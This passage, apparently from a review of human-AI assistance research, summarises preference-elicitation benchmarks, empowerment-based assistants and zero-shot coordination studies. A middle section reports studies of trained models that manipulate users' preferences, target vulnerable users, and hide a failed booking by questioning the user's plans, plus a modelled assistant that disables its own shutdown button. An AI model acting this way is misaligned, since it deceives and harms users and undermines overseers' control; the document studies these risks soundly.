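CoShop, the test built on CoPref, has 100 simulated users for each of three kinds of product. Each user has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly, but starts out aware of only a few of its features (for clothes, about 4 out of 37 on average). The agent can talk to the user and show products for up to five turns. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one, judging only by the features they have learned to care about. The team succeeds if the user picks the target.

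| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Saracay and colleagues attribute these scores to how little the users learned, not to the search for items. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given all the preferences at the start, it scored 94.3% on average, compared with 27.6% in CoShop. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when users could answer any question, but 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. The agents' instructions summarised the theory, yet the median number of explanations was zero for every model. The agents also tended to describe products by the features the user already knew about. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 36% to 46%.

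This diagnosis is convincing but incomplete. Even when the model could learn every preference by asking, GPT-5.2 scored far below what most models achieved with full information, so ordinary failures to find out what the user wanted also matter. Some final reports left out or misstated features, which made the right product hard to recognise. Two of the smaller models often failed to finish searching for films and books even when they were given every preference.

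In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to help people work out what they want. Their simulated user might ask for a poem about an animal without yet realising that they want it to be about a pet, and specifically a cat. The user cannot ask for a cat until the model has mentioned or shown something close to it. The model earns a point for each wish the user forms and loses up to a point for a long reply.

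On creative writing, a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 45.2 out of 100 for uncovering users' wishes after training, compared with 39.0 when it was only told to help users explore. CollabLLM scored slightly lower than the untrained model it was built from, because the simulated users could not answer its questions. In a study with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model, a difference of one person in groups of about 25.

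Both of these simulated users still have a fixed preference hidden from them as well as from the agent, so the agent can reveal it but cannot create a new one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that someone who starts with no direction would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

### Preferences that change when the person learns more

An assistant that assumes a fixed goal will treat a change of mind as a mistake. Suppose it is 99% sure the cook is making soup, and the cook then passes up two chances in a row to pick up an onion. With the probabilities used earlier (each time, a cook making soup does something else 20% of the time, and a cook making salad 70%), the assistant is still 89% sure of soup. If it allows a 10% chance before each action that the cook has switched dishes, its belief in soup falls to 36%. But allowing for switches also makes it discard good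 evidence faster when the cook has not changed their mind.

Language models handle changes fairly well when the user announces them. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned standard problems into conversations in which a scripted user adds details, corrects them or switches to a related task. GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of school maths problems when they were stated in one message, 97.0% after two corrections, 87.5% after two switches of task, and 80.5% when the conversation included two changes of each kind. The model seems to have more trouble working out which earlier details still apply to a new task than replacing one detail with another.

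*ACCORD* (2026) tests how well models handle preference changes that the user does not announce. A language model plays the user in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios, which cover four kinds of preference. The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models, satisfied each kind on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated: the user reveals it only if asked | shoe size | 0.80 | 0.88 |
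| Flexible: the user would accept something else | a king-size bed | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable: the user has to fall back on another choice | a colour that is out of stock | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered: the user forms it only when the agent mentions the feature | carbon-fibre plates in running shoes | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Claude satisfied every preference in only 26% of the shopping scenarios and 21% of the travel ones. Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the agent gets partial credit when it misses one. In travel, three of the five models did worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones, although *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind throughout. The very low shopping score for triggered preferences is also based on only about 35 of them. Still, it makes sense that they are harder in shopping, where the agent searches more than a million products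 and can mention only a few of their features.

The agents did not consistently do better when told to decide before each step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user. The simulated user reveals a triggered preference only when the agent mentions the right feature, so a general question cannot uncover it.

### Carrying preferences from one session to the next

Once someone has worked out what they like, they shouldn't have to explain it again the next day. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory of the user's preferences. After each session, the agent updates its notes with what it learned. It receives the notes at the start of the next session, and a language model picks out the relevant parts at each turn.

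The researchers tested the memory with 100 simulated users, who each had three preferences about how the agent should work with them, such as wanting the key points at the end. Each user solved 20 problems, one per session, in each of five subjects. With memory, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate rose from 41.8% to 46.4%, and users had to restate a preference 1.96 times per session, down from 2.98. Most of the reduction in effort came in the first five sessions. Qwen-2.5-7B did slightly worse with memory at first. After the researchers trained it to write better notes, its success rate was 3.4 percentage points higher than without memory.

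Some of the gain in success comes from the simulation's design, because the simulated users ignored helpful information if the agent presented it in a way they disliked. A study with 19 people supports the finding that memory saves effort. By their third session, people working on code needed a median of 6 turns with memory and 10 without.

The simulated preferences never changed, and the human participants followed preferences they had adopted for the study. The results therefore show that memory helps when preferences are stable. If someone's preferences change, old notes could make the agent slower to notice, as with the assistant that is 99% sure the goal is soup.

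### Why an agent might change what people want

An agent that is rewarded for satisfying preferences may get more reward by shifting them toward something easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, with a model in which θ can change and the agent can influence how it changes. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied.

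Suppose encouragement earns the assistant 2 points a week. Soothing loses 4 points in the first week, while Alice still objects, and earns 6 points in every week after that. (The numbers are invented.) Over three weeks, soothing earns 8 points and encouragement earns 6. The argument has four premises, and in this example the incentive disappears if any one of them is false:

- **The agent can change what Alice wants.** If she never came round, soothing would lose 4 points every week.
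- **The new preference is easier to satisfy.** If encouragement also earned 6 points a week, it would win by 18 to 8.
- **The reward depends on what Alice wants at the time.** If her original preference counted throughout, soothing would lose 4 points every week, however happy she became.
- **The reward covers a long enough period.** Over two weeks, encouragement earns 4 points and soothing only 2.

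Some evidence supports the first premise. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI or a person about personal issues. The paper reports that their preferences shifted even when they had not chosen AI support.

The third premise holds for many recommender systems, which count clicks as they happen. Carroll and colleagues point out that some harmful influence increases reward immediately, so rewarding the agent only for immediate results, as the fourth premise might suggest, would not prevent it. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but loses the user's trust later. In that case, rewarding the agent over a longer period discourages it from using clickbait.

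An incentive matters only if training leads the agent to act on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on approval from simulated users. Some of these users gave higher ratings when the model encouraged habits such as drug use, and the model learned to do so within a few rounds of training. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to target them and behave normally with everyone else.

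This is good evidence that training can produce such strategies, but weaker evidence about lasting changes in users' preferences, because most of these users already wanted to do the harmful thing and the conversations lasted only one or two turns.

### Helping someone form a view and steering them

In another test by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking failed without the user being able to see it. The chatbot sometimes then asked whether the user was sure they wanted to visit New York in this weather. A travel agent who had checked the forecast might ask the same question to be helpful, but the chatbot had learned to ask it because users gave it bad ratings when it admitted the error.

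Influencing what a person wants can therefore be acceptable, as when an agent explains lug depth to a hiker. Influence becomes steering when the agent gains from the person forming one preference rather than another, and chooses what to say or show for that reason. One agent might explain the advantages of shallow and deep treads and show both, while another might show only deep treads because those are in stock. The hiker could buy the same boots from either agent and be equally pleased with them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can satisfy people's expressed preferences either by respecting their agency or by shaping what they want, so satisfaction alone doesn't show which it did.

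Testers therefore need to look at how the preference formed as well as whether the agent satisfied it. For example, they could change which boots are in stock and see whether the agent's explanation of treads changes too.

### Whose preference should count

Suppose Alice now asks for a burger. If the assistant goes by her earlier preference, it should refuse. Refusing protects her from being talked out of her plan, but it could also hold her to a plan she has good reason to abandon, such as a diet based on a mistaken diagnosis. Satisfying an earlier preference can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that follows his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he was miserable.

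If the later preference counts, Alice gets her burger. This respects her as she is now and lets her learn from experience. But under this rule, any influence that leaves her satisfied is acceptable, including the soothing that changed her mind.

A third answer is to follow what Alice would want if she were fully informed and had thought it through. This would discount a preference that rests on false reassurance. But nobody can observe what she would want under those conditions, so someone has to decide which information and how much reflection are enough, and an assistant could use that discretion to justify overruling her. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that developers should follow legitimate changes of preference and may ignore others, which requires knowing why the person's preference changed.

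Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that avoids choosing between versions of a person. The agent may act only if every version would find the result at least as good as if the agent had done nothing. Both versions of Alice might welcome a healthy meal that tastes good, for instance. But when the versions disagree strongly, the rule often leaves the agent unable to act. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in total and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical.

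Alice's case is easier than most because she said in advance how to treat her later requests. The assistant could also have asked her at that point what would count as a real change of mind, such as repeating the request a week later. The wait would protect her from acting on a passing craving, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from influencing her decision by soothing her worries during that week.

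## Helping without working out the goal

An assistant can sometimes help without knowing what the person wants. Unlocking the doors of a building, for example, helps someone whether they are going to the kitchen or the garden. In this approach, the assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens next. This is attractive when people have not formed a preference or may change it.

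### What empowerment measures

The idea began with single agents, such as animals and robots. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information an agent could send through its environment, from its actions to what it later observes. For a person who can see the whole situation s, this is

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the person's next action or series of actions, S′ is the state that follows, and p(a) is the probability of each action. The mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

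I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Suppose someone is in a room and can make one move. If every door is locked, they stay whatever they do, and their empowerment is 0 bits. With one door unlocked, they can stay or leave, which gives 1 bit. With three doors unlocked, each to a different place, there are four outcomes and 2 bits. When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes. Unreliable doors add less. If the only unlocked door jams half the time, empowerment is 0.32 bits instead of 1. If a guard moves the person from room to room at random, many futures are possible but empowerment is 0, because the person's actions do not affect which one occurs.

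Klyubin and colleagues argue that many things are worth having because they provide options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move somewhere better, and money gives a person more choices. An assistant that increases someone's options doesn't need a list of possible goals, so it avoids failures caused by the true goal missing from that list.

The maximum in the formula covers every way the person could behave, including ways they never would. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses effective empowerment, the information carried by the actions people actually take. Someone who leaves the room half the time has 1 bit of effective empowerment, and someone who leaves one time in ten has 0.47 bits. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because the assistant can learn it by watching the person.

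Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment, E, and J, the person's average reward over all the goals they might have:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here β is the person's reliability in the Boltzmann model and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that their goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, since cooks care much more about whether there is soup than about which tile a plate stands on. The guarantee covers only the average reward, so a person with an unusual goal could still do badly.

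### From single agents to assistants

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to assistance in *AvE* and tested it with real people. They describe a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two well-chosen ones, so the robot has no reason to open them all.

In their first experiment, a simulated person was in the middle of a grid, surrounded by blocks that an assistant could move. The table shows the results of 100 trials with different goals.

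| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when the list of goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither of them made progress.

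Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. An AI copilot that could not see the site adjusted the player's commands. Both versions of the copilot earned rewards for successful landings, and one also earned a bonus for keeping the craft in states from which random moves led to widely different positions. The bonus is a rough but quickly computed substitute for empowerment. People landed 33% of the time with the bonus version and 17% with the other, mainly because the bonus version kept the craft slow and stable. These figures do not show whether either copilot was better than flying alone.

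Myers and colleagues extended the method to more complicated settings. Their program learns to make two predictions of future states, one using the person's latest action and one without it. The assistant earns more reward when including the action improves the prediction. In one Overcooked kitchen, it scored 91 points with a simulated cook, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 39 for one that inferred the reward. In another kitchen, it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. This follows the cook's lead but could delay the soup. The researchers did not test the assistant with real people.

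### Empower: write the predictable part, then stop

Programming assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to stop before that point. Their method, Empower, uses finished programs and needs no ratings from people:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
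2. Have a language model read the first part and estimate the probability of each token that actually comes next. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and keep the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. The product of the probabilities is 0.95 after one token, 0.86 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.23 after four, so the assistant learns to stop after the third. If the first three tokens complete the line that opens a loop, the programmer then decides what the loop does.

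This relates to empowerment because predictable typing carries little information about how the program will turn out. If the assistant does that typing, the person reaches the next real choice sooner. The connection is loose, though, because the method measures how hard a token is to predict, which is only an upper limit on how much the token influences the rest of the program. For example, a variable's name can be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does.

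Empower also requires some inference. Predicting the next line takes some idea of what the programmer is doing, and the assistant in the simulations was instructed to infer what the person wanted to write next. But Empower avoids listing possible goals, learning a reward or interrupting the person with questions.

### What the Empower experiments found

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant with 18 people. Each person worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for up to 15 minutes. The order of the assistants was random. Both were based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The baseline assistant had no extra training and could write at most 20 tokens at a time.

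| Measure | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions than the other assistant, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher. But people rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from either assistant, and these figures imply that each person accepted slightly fewer suggestions from Empower in total, about 17 compared with 21. The clearest benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. The published results don't show whether people solved the problems faster, and a better baseline might have narrowed the gap between the two assistants.

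The threshold also differed between experiments. It was about 6% in the study with people, so the assistant in the example would have continued past the fourth token. It was about 80% in the main simulations, so the assistant would have stopped after the second. The right stopping point evidently depends on the user, or at least on how the researchers measure success.

In those simulations, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Ellis and colleagues report that Empower increased the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained to write continuations of a fixed length. Their detailed results suggest a smaller average. Compared with training on 20-token continuations, the gains range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%. For example, success rose from 7.0% to 17.6% with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and Gemma 3 as the programmer.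 The abstract of the later conference version omits the 192% figure. The gain is still large, but the programmer never worked alone in the simulations, so they do not show whether it did better with Empower than without an assistant. The model playing the programmer had also written the programs used for training, which probably made its code easier to predict than a stranger's.

Predictable code can also be wrong. The training programs were a language model's attempts at 4,138 problems, and the researchers did not remove attempts that failed the problems' tests. The model that estimated the probabilities was not given the problem. One of the two problems in the human study numbers the rows of a grid from 1, while Python indexing starts at 0, so the most common way to look up a square would read the wrong one.

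People's preference for an assistant also doesn't show that it empowers them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. They use a different sense of empowerment, in which people are disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not their own or their actions conflict with their values. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe risks of disempowerment were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk.

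### When more options do not help

Many goals require giving up options. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because a landed craft has fewer places it can go. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage a family from having a child for that reason.

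People can also have more options than they can handle. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals:

power = log₂ Σ_g C(g)²

C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they tried, with a discount for delay. Suppose a diner with β = 2 gains 1 point for choosing the dish they want from a menu and nothing for any other. They choose correctly 60% of the time from 6 dishes and 28% of the time from 20. Lengthening the menu from 6 dishes to 20 raises empowerment from 2.6 to 4.3 bits, because empowerment is calculated as if the diner could use every option perfectly. Power on Heitzig and Potham's measure falls from 1.09 to 0.65 bits, and for this diner it is highest with 6 dishes.

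Their measure also gives an assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delays matter little, the assistant should ask once before acting. An assistant that maximises standard empowerment would have no reason to ask, because the formula does not include human mistakes.

Empowerment may also come from influence over things that nobody wants. A control panel that sets a lamp to one of 1,024 colours provides 10 bits of empowerment, while one that chooses between soup and salad provides only 1, but a hungry cook needs the food. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved that someone who can reliably attain many distinct goals must have a certain amount of empowerment, but that having this empowerment does not guarantee the ability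 to attain them. For example, swapping the soup and salad buttons without telling the cook leaves the empowerment at 1 bit, yet the cook now gets the wrong dish every time. This is a strong argument against using empowerment alone as an assistant's aim.

Measuring attainable goals requires a model of how people pursue each goal, and Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed only simplified cases. In one, the assistant usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive the person of its help. The assistant might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them attain more goals.

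### When helping one person limits another

An assistant can give its user more influence by taking it from someone else, for example by clearing a corridor and leaving the boxes in front of a neighbour's door. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in small simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The table shows how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

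| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant trained to empower the user pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did not solve the problem, and it was much worse for the bystander when it could freeze them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the empowering assistant had less to gain from stopping them.

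The researchers then trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

A simple sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to whoever has least:

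combined power = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · power of person h)

A larger ξ gives more protection to the person with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined power of 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, their combined power is negative however much the other gains. Someone still has to choose ξ and decide which bystanders to count.

### When the assistant still needs the goal

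Empowerment is most useful when the assistant can easily keep several options open. If it can fetch both a pot and a bowl, it does not need to know whether the cook wants soup or salad. If it can fetch only one, either choice makes one dish possible, so an assistant guided by empowerment has no reason to prefer one over the other. An assistant that infers goals would see the cook pick up an onion, infer that the cook wants soup, and fetch the pot. The goal also matters when reaching it means giving up other options, as in landing a spacecraft.

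Du and colleagues propose combining the two methods. In their grid, the assistant that inferred goals failed when it blocked the true goal and the person waited next to it. If it had then switched to increasing the person's empowerment, it would have moved the block out of the way.

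## Working with a partner never met before

Two cooks who both want soup can still get in each other's way. When they meet in a narrow passage, they can each keep left or each keep right, as long as both do the same. This is a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if both partners follow it. An agent that joins a stranger has none of the conventions that people settle without noticing when they cook together for a week. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for working well with such a partner from the first encounter.

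### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers without talking. If they pick the same lever, they score the points it is worth, and otherwise they score nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

An agent in self-play tries levers with a copy of itself until the two happen to pick the same one, and the reward then strengthens that choice. The copies settle on one of the 1-point levers, a private convention that earns them the full point every time. An agent trained the same way in a separate run has probably settled on a different lever, so when the two are paired they match only once in nine tries and earn 0.11 points on average.

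With a stranger, the 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that stands out. Two players who both reason this way score 0.9 every time. Suppose the partner picks that lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Choosing the 0.9 lever then scores 0.9q on average, and choosing any 1-point lever scores (1 − q)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better whenever q is above about 11%. Agents trained by self-play never learn to choose it, because two copies of one agent can always score 1 by choosing the same 1-point lever.

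People can often also coordinate by relying on shared background. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same famous meeting place, and two people facing a row of levers might both pull the one on the left. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude this background, which an agent trained only with copies of itself would not have anyway.

More players have more conventions to disagree about. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents must each reach a different one of four goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

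### When self-play agents met people

By 2019, self-play had produced agents that could beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, although they had never practised with people. Carroll and colleagues explain why this success need not extend to cooperation. In a competitive game, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply, so a human mistake only helps it. In one of their examples, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7. An agent in a cooperative game relies on its partner's best reply, so a mistake hurts them both, as in a second example where the agent expects 8 points and gets 1.

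They built the Overcooked test to look for this effect, with five kitchens that need different kinds of coordination. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they must go round a central counter without meeting head-on. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them round it. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a shorter route to different things.

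Sixty people played in all five kitchens, each with one of three kinds of agent: one trained in self-play, one trained in a group of agents that all learned together, and one trained with a cloned human model. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either of the other kinds, though in two kitchens they only about matched the better of the other two.

The agents seemed to fail by following conventions their partners didn't share. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for that soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, agents acted as if everyone would move in one direction for a given job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

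The gap was smaller than in tests with simulated partners, probably because real people adapted. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one delivery route even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to stay out of the way. The team's score therefore depended partly on people adjusting to the agent.

Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents need to learn from human data. But this data is expensive to collect for every new task, and much of the later research has tried to do without it.

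### Removing the arbitrary choices

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, changes self-play so that private conventions stop paying. In every training game, the program shuffles the labels separately for each player. One player's third lever may be the other's seventh, so "pull the third lever" now earns only 1/9 of a point on average. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap places with, so it always earns 0.9, and training settles on it. In symbols, the agent looks for the policies that maximise

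E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the team's expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints about colours and numbers, and try to build five stacks of cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. The colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffled them. The table shows average scores for agents playing with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs. The "card prediction" agents were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

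| Training | With own copy | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four score almost the same when paired with themselves, so self-play scores can't predict how an agent will do with strangers. One self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run took it to mean "play your second card".

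Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Even so, 45% of the games with the other-play agent ended early because the team had made too many mistakes.

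Other-play requires someone to list the interchangeable parts of the game in advance, which is easy for card colours but much harder for most jobs. It also leaves some private conventions in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't prevent this. Hu and colleagues offered a proof that no training rule does better than other-play when both players use the same rule, but *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the proof as informal and sets out a more rigorous test of what is optimal.

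### Practising with varied partners

Another approach trains the agent to cope with many conventions rather than changing the conventions themselves. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe one version, fictitious co-play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play, which produced partners with different conventions. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each, then trained a new agent with all 96 partners. The partners did not learn during this stage, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

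The agent did much better when its practice partners included the less skilled versions. Paired with a cloned human model, it delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when it had practised only with fully trained partners. Paired with an untrained partner, it delivered 8.6, compared with 1.0. Adding practice partners with different kinds of neural network brought no further improvement.

In a study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a cloned human model. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent. It used both pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without training on human data, but weaker evidence that human data are useless, because the cloned model learned from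 only a few recorded games per kitchen.

The method does not account for differences in taste. The agent in the earlier example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, which puts onions in a tomato lover's soup, was trained this way. Tomato soup took extra moves in that kitchen, so every partner in the training pool had learned to make onion soup, though the partners varied in how well they cooked and where they walked.

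Later methods try to make the pool more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method for finding partners whose conventions clash with those already in the pool. In Coordination Ring, people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The convention found by ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the situations where conventions mattered.

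Even a varied set of training partners can leave out many ways of doing a task. In Kang and colleagues' game with four goals, agents trained by fictitious co-play scored 987 with their own copies but only 236 with agents from other training runs. Self-play scored 77 with agents from other runs. Kang and colleagues instead penalised each training partner for entering randomly chosen states, so that it had to find another way to do the task. An agent trained with those partners scored 957 with unfamiliar partners.

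### Practising in varied kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if a single agent had to play in many kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this with a program that can generate more than 10^17 different kitchens. Their agent practised only with itself, but in a new kitchen each game.

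An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorise a routine such as "go to the third square from the left and interact", but in a new kitchen that square might be a wall. When the kitchen keeps changing, only general habits keep earning points, such as taking an onion to a pot that needs it and staying out of the other cook's way. These habits are also more likely to suit a stranger. Changing the kitchen has some of the same effect as shuffling the levers, because it removes the landmarks that an arbitrary convention depends on, and nobody has to list the interchangeable parts.

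Fictitious co-play and E3T both scored zero on 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen. E3T is a strong method that adds randomness to the training partner and teaches the agent to predict that partner's moves. Both methods had trained their agents in a single kitchen, and the agents' skill did not carry over to the new ones.

Eighty people then played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Teams with the cross-environment agent did better than teams with the fictitious co-play agent, although only the fictitious co-play agent had practised in the test kitchen. Teams with E3T, which had also practised there, scored higher still. But people rated the cross-environment agents higher, and the difference from E3T was significant for a version given some extra practice in the test kitchen. That practice made the agent worse in unfamiliar kitchens.

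The cross-environment agent also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way so readily may have lowered its score when the person played badly, so the score alone would not have reflected part of what people liked about it.

### Varied partners and varied kitchens together

Cross-environment training does not remove every private convention. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, examined a group of agents trained this way and found that they still disagreed. With an onion in hand in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to go round clockwise and others anticlockwise. The researchers made use of these disagreements in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which works as follows:

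1. Train eight agents separately in self-play across random kitchens, and save an early, a middle and a late version of each.
2. Set two of the agents aside for testing, and stop the other six from learning any further.
3. Train a new agent with a random partner from those six, at a random stage of its training, in a random kitchen.
4. At the same time, train the new agent to predict the next state of the kitchen from everything it has seen and its own next action.

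The prediction task makes the agent learn about its partner. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, the agent can predict how many onions the pot will soon hold only if it can tell what the partner is about to do. The agent therefore maximises

average team reward − λ · prediction error

where the average covers both partners and kitchens, and λ sets how much the predictions count.

Seventy-three people played one short game with each of six agents, in random order. Each person played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. One agent was CECP, and the other five were fictitious co-play, CoMeDi, the original cross-environment agent, one trained with another kind of varied partner pool, and one rewarded for identifying its partner. Teams with CECP scored significantly higher than teams with any of the others. People also rated CECP as more adaptive, less frustrating and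 less often in their way.

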